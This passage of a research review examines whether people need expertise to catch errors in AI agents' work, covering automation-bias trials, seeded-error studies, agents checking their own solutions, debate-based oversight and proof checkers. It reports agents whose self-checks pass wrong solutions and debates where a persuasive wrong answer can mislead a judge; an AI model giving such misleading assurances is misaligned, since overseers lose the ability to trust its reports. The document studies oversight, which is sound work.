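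The students using the agent rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot group did, and across both groups these ratings tracked the actual scores. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, participants were confident even when they missed defects. People may be better at judging whether they understand a program than whether it is correct. If so, a manager would learn more by asking them whether they understand it. Most of the students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

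Balepur and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment measures understanding rather than the ability to catch defects. It also involved one small task, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026 standards.

### Learning something new with AI

Until recently, most programmers gained the knowledge they use to review code by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when an AI assistant takes over some of that work. Their participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once.

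Each engineer had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested the skill a reviewer needs most, finding and diagnosing errors in code. This is probably because the engineers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to resolve them themselves. The result is somewhat more believable because Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want it.

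The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

| How the engineers used AI | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
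| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The people who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as those who had no AI, and were the second-fastest of the six groups. Those who relied on the assistant for debugging scored lowest and were also slow. But the groups are tiny, and people were not assigned to them. Engineers who were curious or already understood the ideas may have been more likely to ask good questions, and might have scored well whatever they did.

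### How future reviewers might learn

The two trials suggest that a junior employee who hands tasks to an agent can produce work that looks as good as anyone else's while learning less from it. Neither the employee nor the manager then has an obvious reason to change anything, so the company could eventually run short of people who can check its agents, as Bainbridge feared for industrial plants.

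The evidence for that longer story is thin, however. Both trials tested people within a couple of hours of starting. After a few weeks of using Trio, the engineers in the AI group might have caught up or fallen further behind. Participants also took the tests without a capable AI assistant, which a future reviewer will almost certainly have. Some of what they failed to learn may not matter, just as few programmers now need to know how a processor stores numbers. Knowing what to suspect seems more likely to stay useful, at least as long as agents' work still contains silent defects that people need to find.

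The problem, if it is real, may be fixable. The results by pattern of use suggest that an assistant does little harm when people use it to understand the work, and some tools are now designed to make people use it this way. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 54 programming learners used an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that withheld complete solutions, or a system that also withheld them but added a workbench for running and debugging code. The learners with the workbench improved the most. This is encouraging, since the workbench gave them practice at debugging, the skill Shen and Tamkin found lacking. But the trial tested the paper's own system, and each group had fewer than 20 people.

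An employer could also copy the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* by slipping known defects into a junior's review queue and then showing them which ones they missed. The experiment did not test whether the improvement lasts, but that would be easy to find out.

### Whether professionals lose skills they already have

Experienced people might also lose skills they stop using. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. Many clinics now use software that marks suspicious spots in real time. If doctors come to depend on it, they should find fewer growths when they work without it.

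Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, a common type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI software and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have produced some or all of this drop of six percentage points in a few months. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs testing, not as an established effect.

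In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. After the removal, they found no drop in the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor detected at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

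| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, their results were statistically no different from before they had it, allowing for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed throughout. So the software had no lasting effect on the doctors' skill, good or bad.

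The Norwegian study followed the same doctors through all three phases and adjusted for the kinds of patients they saw, but like the Polish study, it compared one period with another and had no control group. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their results noisy. Even so, the margins of error in both groups are just narrow enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian study could easily have missed a smaller loss of skill. On balance, large and rapid deskilling looks less likely than it did from the Polish result alone.

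A doctor using this software still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout, and so keeps practising. Someone who gives an agent a whole analysis and reads the summary gets much less practice, so the Norwegian result is less reassuring for them.

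## Experiments in which experts missed errors

Even the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* left six of their 14 silent defects in place. Doctors, teachers and researchers also miss errors in their own fields. They may defer to the machine, run out of time, face a question just outside their specialty, or overlook an error because it is small. An organisation needs to know which of these caused the miss, because hiring a better expert helps with only some of them.

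Most of these experiments use seeded errors, which researchers plant on purpose. The AI system usually gives a short answer or a score, which should be easier to check than the output of a long agent run.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case, they could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians were offered ChatGPT's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

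Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Real advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

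These averages understate the effect of the errors because they include three cases where the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points on the other three. The physicians would still have been right about 60% of the time on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

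The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as they would a person's. The design doesn't quite support that, because no group worked without AI. The physicians who received faulty advice may have done worse because it misled them, or because they lacked the good advice that helped the others.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by recording doctors' answers before they saw the AI's. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with help from CORA, an agent that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 answers, they corrected 110 and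 changed 23 from right to wrong.

CORA therefore helped the physicians on balance, but they did not reliably catch its mistakes. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physicians kept their own answer 31 times (65%).

The physicians also rated whether each of CORA's sources supported its answer. They kept 23 of 25 right answers when they thought no source did, but only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. So they were checking the sources, but one that seemed to support a wrong answer could still mislead them. However, the researchers did not assign the sources at random, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

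### Deference to the machine

An experiment that isolates deference has to keep the error the same and change only who supposedly made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and then gave a mark of their own. Some read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an AI grading system had.

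The mark of 5 was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject. The table shows how far their own marks were from the fair mark on average.

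| | "A colleague gave the 5" | "An AI system gave the 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining unfairness of the harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, although that estimate is imprecise.

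Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that people read strictness in an AI system as competence but don't give a lenient one the same benefit of the doubt, which could explain why the direction of the error mattered. To test this, the researchers asked the teachers what they thought of the grader. In the harsh version, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The evidence for this explanation is less convincing than the evidence for the label's effect. The teachers answered the questions about the grader after they had given their mark, so their opinions may have followed from the mark instead of causing it. The paper is also inconsistent, because it reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, whereas the explanation requires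 them to have rated the AI system as more able in the harsh one.

The label also explains only a small part of the unfairness. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.4 points away from the fair mark, which they could have worked out from the list. They seem to have stayed close to the first number they saw, and a manager who reviews a colleague's work probably does the same.

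Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology appeared to defer most to the harsh AI mark, although the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. Years of teaching experience made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence about the value of knowing a subject, because the list had already supplied the subject knowledge.

Physicians can be led to defer less to AI advice without learning more medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher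 than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians without traffic lights may have known enough to catch more of the errors but not looked hard enough, or those with traffic lights may simply have obeyed them.

Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A general warning to distrust AI would make that problem worse.

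### Too much to check

Some reviews are so laborious that specialists do badly even without advice from a machine. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check reports that AI research agents had written from the scientific literature. Each specialist proposed six research questions in areas where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. They then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about and judged about 40 claims from each.

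A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. To make the false ones, the researchers took real sentences from the reports and introduced an error, such as attributing a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping an important qualification. They did not need to be experts in every field, because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. For the true ones, they picked narrow claims with a clear citation, such as a single statistic, and checked them against the source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

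Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, though they had reported high confidence. The final test set had 143 of these claims, 120 of which the researchers had altered, so the specialists gave about 56 wrong verdicts. At least 33 of those must have been on altered claims, because only 23 claims were genuine.

The specialists' accuracy improved when they reviewed the work of a verifier, an AI agent that judges whether a claim is correct. The verifier gave its own verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. Over three further rounds, each with a stronger verifier, accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

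The specialists did not just copy the verifier. In the first of these rounds, they accepted its correction on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and it had got right. They kept their original judgment on 19 of the 23 claims that they had got right and it had got wrong.

No comparison group rechecked the claims without a verifier, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. That probably wasn't the main reason, because in that round the specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the first verifier had got wrong. The specialists seem to have been better at judging evidence than at finding it.

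Workload is a likely reason for the poor start. Huang and colleagues say that verifying one claim can take hours. Building the whole set of 944 claims took a little over 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. But they didn't vary the time available, so their study doesn't show how much better the specialists would have done with more time. Heavy work may also increase deference. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people are more likely to go along with an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently.

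### Small errors and unfamiliar topics

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people with teaching experience could spot bad judgments by an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve raters from universities in Taiwan watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI system's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

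To seed errors, the researchers changed some of the AI system's scores by at least two points. They then removed cases where the right score was unclear, which left 26 seeded errors. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a catch. The raters caught 44% of the seeded errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores.

Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the seeded error | Catch rate |
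|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

They also caught 51% of scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too harsh. This is consistent with the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI marks, though 26 errors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Some of the misses may have been differences of opinion, because a single researcher decided the correct scores and the raters had agreed only moderately with one another in the first round.

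At these rates, if 40 out of 1,000 scores were wrong, the raters would catch about 18 of them and object to 96 correct ones.

The seeded errors were also relatively fair tests, because the researchers had removed any that a rater could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. One narrator made a real error of that kind, placing the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it happens before meiosis begins. The AI system flagged the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. The raters took part as experts in teaching, and recognising this error required knowledge of biology.

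Medical training can also be too general for the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly sorted the patients by whether they were highly sensitive to a new drug, but in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome right after deciding whether to treat, so they had the evidence to discover that the sorting was meaningless.

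In one experiment, participants treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and judged the drug more effective in the first group. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, but the physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other on a scale from 0 to 100. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier experiment.

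Vinas and colleagues invented the disease so that prior knowledge could not help. Following the classification may be reasonable for a doctor who knows nothing else about a disease, but that doesn't explain why the doctors kept believing it as the evidence built up. The result suggests that being a doctor gives little protection against such errors by itself. A cardiologist who reviews an agent's analysis of a skin disease may be in a similar position.

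### Noticing an error and acting on it

An experiment that measures only whether reviewers detect errors can overstate how useful they are, because a reviewer who recognises that something is wrong may still fail to change the work, reject it or tell someone who can.

The EduPanel raters revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI system's score contained a seeded error, and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues correctly conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the AI system's score did not replace the rater's. If a rater had given a video a 4, then saw the AI system give it a 1 and disagreed, the rater was right to keep the 4.

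An agent's work, by contrast, usually goes ahead unless somebody changes it, so a reviewer who notices a strange total but approves the report anyway has let the error through. Goulas and colleagues' measure is closer to this, because they looked at the mark each teacher finally gave. But they didn't ask the teachers whether they had noticed that the 5 was wrong. Some may have seen the problem and been reluctant to overrule the grader by a full three points.

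An organisation that tests its reviewers with seeded errors should therefore record both what they flag and what reaches the client. If a reviewer spots errors but doesn't correct them, more time or clearer authority to send work back may help, but more training in the field would do little.

### Experts compared with novices

A study that tests only experts can show that they miss errors, but not that their expertise is useless. The EduPanel raters caught 44% of the seeded errors. If people with no teaching experience would have caught 15%, experience nearly tripled the catch rate, but if they would have caught 45%, it added nothing. Neither EduPanel, DeepFact nor the trial in Pakistan included a comparison group of non-experts.

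An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
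|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms, but they were still right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital with a mostly accurate AI system could therefore easily conclude from its overall results that experience hardly matters. The suggestions were staged, though, and users might stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often.

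In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. An AI system offered them a diagnosis from a picture of the skin, sometimes with an explanation written by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that these explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI system was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI system was wrong.

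This is evidence that expertise helps, but the two groups did different tasks. Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder job of listing the possible diseases. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred more to wrong advice.

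Physicians in the same research deferred more when they saw the AI system's answer before forming their own opinion. This may partly explain why the physicians in Pakistan did worse, since they could read ChatGPT's advice whenever they liked. It can't be the whole explanation, because the dermatology physicians who worked with CORA always answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. Even so, writing down an expected result before opening an agent's work is a precaution that takes little effort for a diagnosis or an account balance, though much more for an analysis that would take the reviewer several days.

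## Can AI help or automatic checks replace the reviewer's expertise?

Expert reviewers are expensive, and the experiments with doctors and teachers show that they miss a lot. An organisation might therefore prefer to give a non-expert an AI assistant or to automate the checking.

### Working outside one's field with AI

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an AI assistant can help people do someone else's job. The experiment involved 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology company that publishes articles about investing on its website. Twelve were web analysts who regularly wrote these articles. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the analysts did but had no experience writing the articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose jobs had nothing to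 do with writing or marketing.

Each employee planned the structure, keywords and main points of an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose which employees could use IG's in-house AI tool. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5. The average scores below come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
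|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders caught up with the analysts in planning. In writing, the marketing specialists came very close, but the technology specialists stayed about half a point behind and did no better than their colleagues without AI, who scored 3.42. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as the technology specialists' score with AI, but the difference between the two scores is too small to matter.

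*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) attributes much of this to editing. The technology specialists wrote as they would for technical documentation. They cut the AI tool's marketing language, made articles too short to do well in search engines, and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. The marketing specialists had not written these articles before either, but they could recognise a good one.

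According to Harvard Business Review, however, many of the technology specialists simply pasted in the AI tool's suggestions. Both accounts could be true of different people, but they have different implications. If editing made the drafts worse, the specialists should have left them alone, and a better AI tool would make their judgment even less necessary. If the drafts were mediocre to begin with, somebody had to know enough to improve them. Scores for the unedited drafts would help show which was the case.

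Rand also reports that writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 minutes without it. If the technology specialists' times were typical, they produced articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time, which may be good enough for an employer who doesn't need the best article.

The experiment was small. If half of the web analysts had AI, the marketing specialists were compared with only six expert writers using AI, too few to establish that the specialists were as good. The groups also differed in more than knowledge, since people who choose to become software developers may enjoy writing less. The experiment covered one kind of task at one company, with a tool from around 2024. A current agent might write an article that needs no editing, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to move as AI improves.

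People can also use AI to learn about a field before reviewing work in it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were randomly assigned to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Those with the language model performed better on average. This is encouraging for people taking on unfamiliar work, but doing a task well after studying is not the same as catching an agent's mistakes in it.

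### Agents that check their own work

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten agents check their own work on tasks done by typing commands on a computer. In each run, the researchers identified the first point at which the agent had a complete solution, recreated that solution and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. This let them compare the result of the agent's own checks with whether the solution was right.

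The agents checked more than 99% of their first solutions. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the agents detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and when their checks found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

A pass meant so little because most first solutions were wrong. The reported rates imply roughly these numbers for every 100 first solutions:

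| | Agent finds an error | Agent finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| 69 wrong solutions | 42 | 27 |
| 31 right solutions | 3 | 28 |

Suppose a stronger agent gets 90 out of 100 solutions right at the first attempt but is no better at checking. About 81 of the 85 solutions it passes would then be correct, but only 6 of the 15 it flags would actually be wrong. A user who reads that all checks passed therefore can't judge how reliable that result is without knowing roughly how often the agent succeeds at this kind of task.

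The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, with individual agents ranging from 24% to 76%. The share of correct solutions still rose by 25 percentage points on average between the first complete solution and the final one, so letting an agent check and revise its work is well worth doing.

Similarly, nearly all the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked something, but many checked the wrong thing. An agent that has misunderstood the task may also build the same misunderstanding into its test. For example, if it wrongly assigns a late payment to April, it may write a test that confirms the payment is in April.

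Training can improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair three smaller models' attempts, then trained the smaller models on those demonstrations. The smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points.

### Judging work that has no test

Luo and colleagues could tell correct answers from incorrect ones because each task came with tests, but much expert work has no tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such case, the choice between proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

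Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both judgments. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wang reran the test in November with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance.

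Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. This mattered most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs where the questions differed. If that figure is comparable with its 60% overall, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, compared with the nine expected from guessing. A consistent bias may be easier to correct than random error, and hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

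The results of *TASTE* call for caution. It has so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The labels are researchers' opinions rather than records of which research succeeded, and the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models did little reasoning and had no web search. More time might help both people and models, and it isn't obvious which would gain more.

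*InsightPro* (2026) reports a much better result for AI. Three experts and several AI models scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields on qualities such as importance and novelty. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Differences in quality may have been easier to see than in *TASTE*, where a single model wrote all the proposals, because these ideas came from six AI systems.

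The exception was soundness, on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. The experts also agreed with one another least on soundness. That is unfortunate, because a reviewer most needs to be able to tell whether a method works. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who used 1,099 real research proposals to build a test of this ability, warn that research agents without a reliable filter could spread flawed methods instead of speeding up good science.

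### Critiques and debates for non-expert judges

An AI system can also leave the decision to a person and supply arguments that help them make it. This approach is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising work that people can't easily judge themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reviews several experiments with this approach. In one, Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed people AI-written critiques of summaries, which helped them find about 50% more flaws.

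In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, which would let the judge reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone. In several experiments, judges were right more often after a debate than after hearing from a single AI system randomly assigned to argue for a right or a wrong answer.

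But many of these experiments used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge was missing only the text, so a quotation could settle what a character did. This differs from lacking the training to read a mammogram, which a quotation can't supply. Recchia and colleagues make the same general point, that success with artificially withheld information may not carry over to hard real-world problems.

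They also explain how the debater with the right answer could lose. An AI system may recognise an answer from many small patterns that it can't put into words. If the wrong answer is easier to argue for, a persuasive case will mislead the judge. This is most likely where AI recognises patterns much better than it explains them, and those may be the tasks where a non-expert most needs help.

Recent results on expert questions are mixed. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, AI explanations misled lay people when the AI system was wrong. The verifiers in *DeepFact* helped a great deal, but they were helping specialists. It is not yet known whether critiques can bring a non-expert up to a specialist's level on these questions. To let researchers test this, Recchia and colleagues assembled worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with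 experts' notes on the errors. On some of the material, experts were better at finding errors than the best models of early 2025.

### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can establish that an argument is valid even if no reader can follow it. The author writes the theorem in a formal language, using definitions that lead back to a short list of basic assumptions, called axioms. The checker tests whether each step of the proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

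Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A whole number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The proof is then short:

a = 2j and b = 2k

a + b = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k)

Since j + k is a whole number, a + b is even. The checker only checks symbols against rules, so it works the same way on these two lines as on a million-line proof. The part of the program that accepts or rejects steps can be small enough for specialists to examine closely, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

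The reader still has to know what the theorem means. Suppose someone carelessly defines a number as even if it equals 2 × k for some fraction k. Then 3 is even, because it equals 2 × 1.5, and a checker will accept a proof that every whole number is even. Real formal languages have similar traps. In Lean, a widely used language, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the author declares the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows.

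A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so finding the error takes someone who knows both the subject and the formal language. That reviewer can skip the proof and concentrate on the theorem and its definitions, which leaves much less to read.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solved a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It proved that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Although a computer checked the proof, five outside experts also reviewed it and accepted it in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

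A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about quantum Yang–Mills theory follows from its formal definitions, but not that those definitions match what physicists mean by such a theory. For example, the official description of the Millennium Prize problem requires a "non-trivial" theory, and someone who knows the field has to decide whether a formal statement captures what "non-trivial" means.

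The committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, which a proof checker does not test. The proof solved only part of the prize problem, which also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that this half was still open in late November. Someone who heard only that a computer had checked the proof could easily miss that part of the problem remained unsolved.

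Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a written specification, such as the accountant's rules about late payments, but they can't use it to prove that the rules are right. Even proving that software meets a specification is difficult in many fields, because nobody has a formal definition of, for example, a walking fly or an article that readers will enjoy.

### Where AI does better than expert review

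AI can also find faults that experts have missed. HAWK was a digital signature method, used to show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

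Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 quintillion times easier. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026).

HAWK's reviewers were trained in the field, so hiring more people like them might not have helped. An organisation checking something as important as HAWK should use AI as well as experts. But an AI search that found nothing would not have shown that HAWK was safe, just as a pass from Luo and colleagues' agents did not show that a solution was right.

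AI may also become so accurate that a weak reviewer does more harm than good. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. An agent running GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly for less than $3 per problem. Because only one answer in 50 was wrong, a physicist from another specialty who overruled the agent would probably introduce more errors than they corrected.

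AI judged research proposals badly in *TASTE*, but it has done well at some AI safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception, and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents probably did well because they could try an idea and measure how well it worked. When ideas are easy to test, good judgment about which one to try first matters less.

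Someone can test the result of each of these tasks. An attack works or fails, a physics problem has a definite answer, and a score goes up or down. For such work, the case that reviewers need less expertise is already strong and will probably get stronger. The case is weaker for choosing what to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

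That limit may not last. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis that found AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. This finding is hard to reconcile with the scores on *TASTE*, though the two may measure different abilities.

Many jobs also mix the two kinds of work. When an agent reconciles a company's accounts, a program can confirm that the totals agree. But whether a disputed invoice should count as this year's income may depend on what the company promised its customer, and the agent may never have seen the contract.

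## What usage records show about expertise and success

Companies that run agents have records of hundreds of thousands of people using them for their own work. These records are good evidence of how people direct agents but weaker evidence of whether people catch errors, because usually nobody has established whether the results were right. In an experiment, researchers choose the task and know the right answer.

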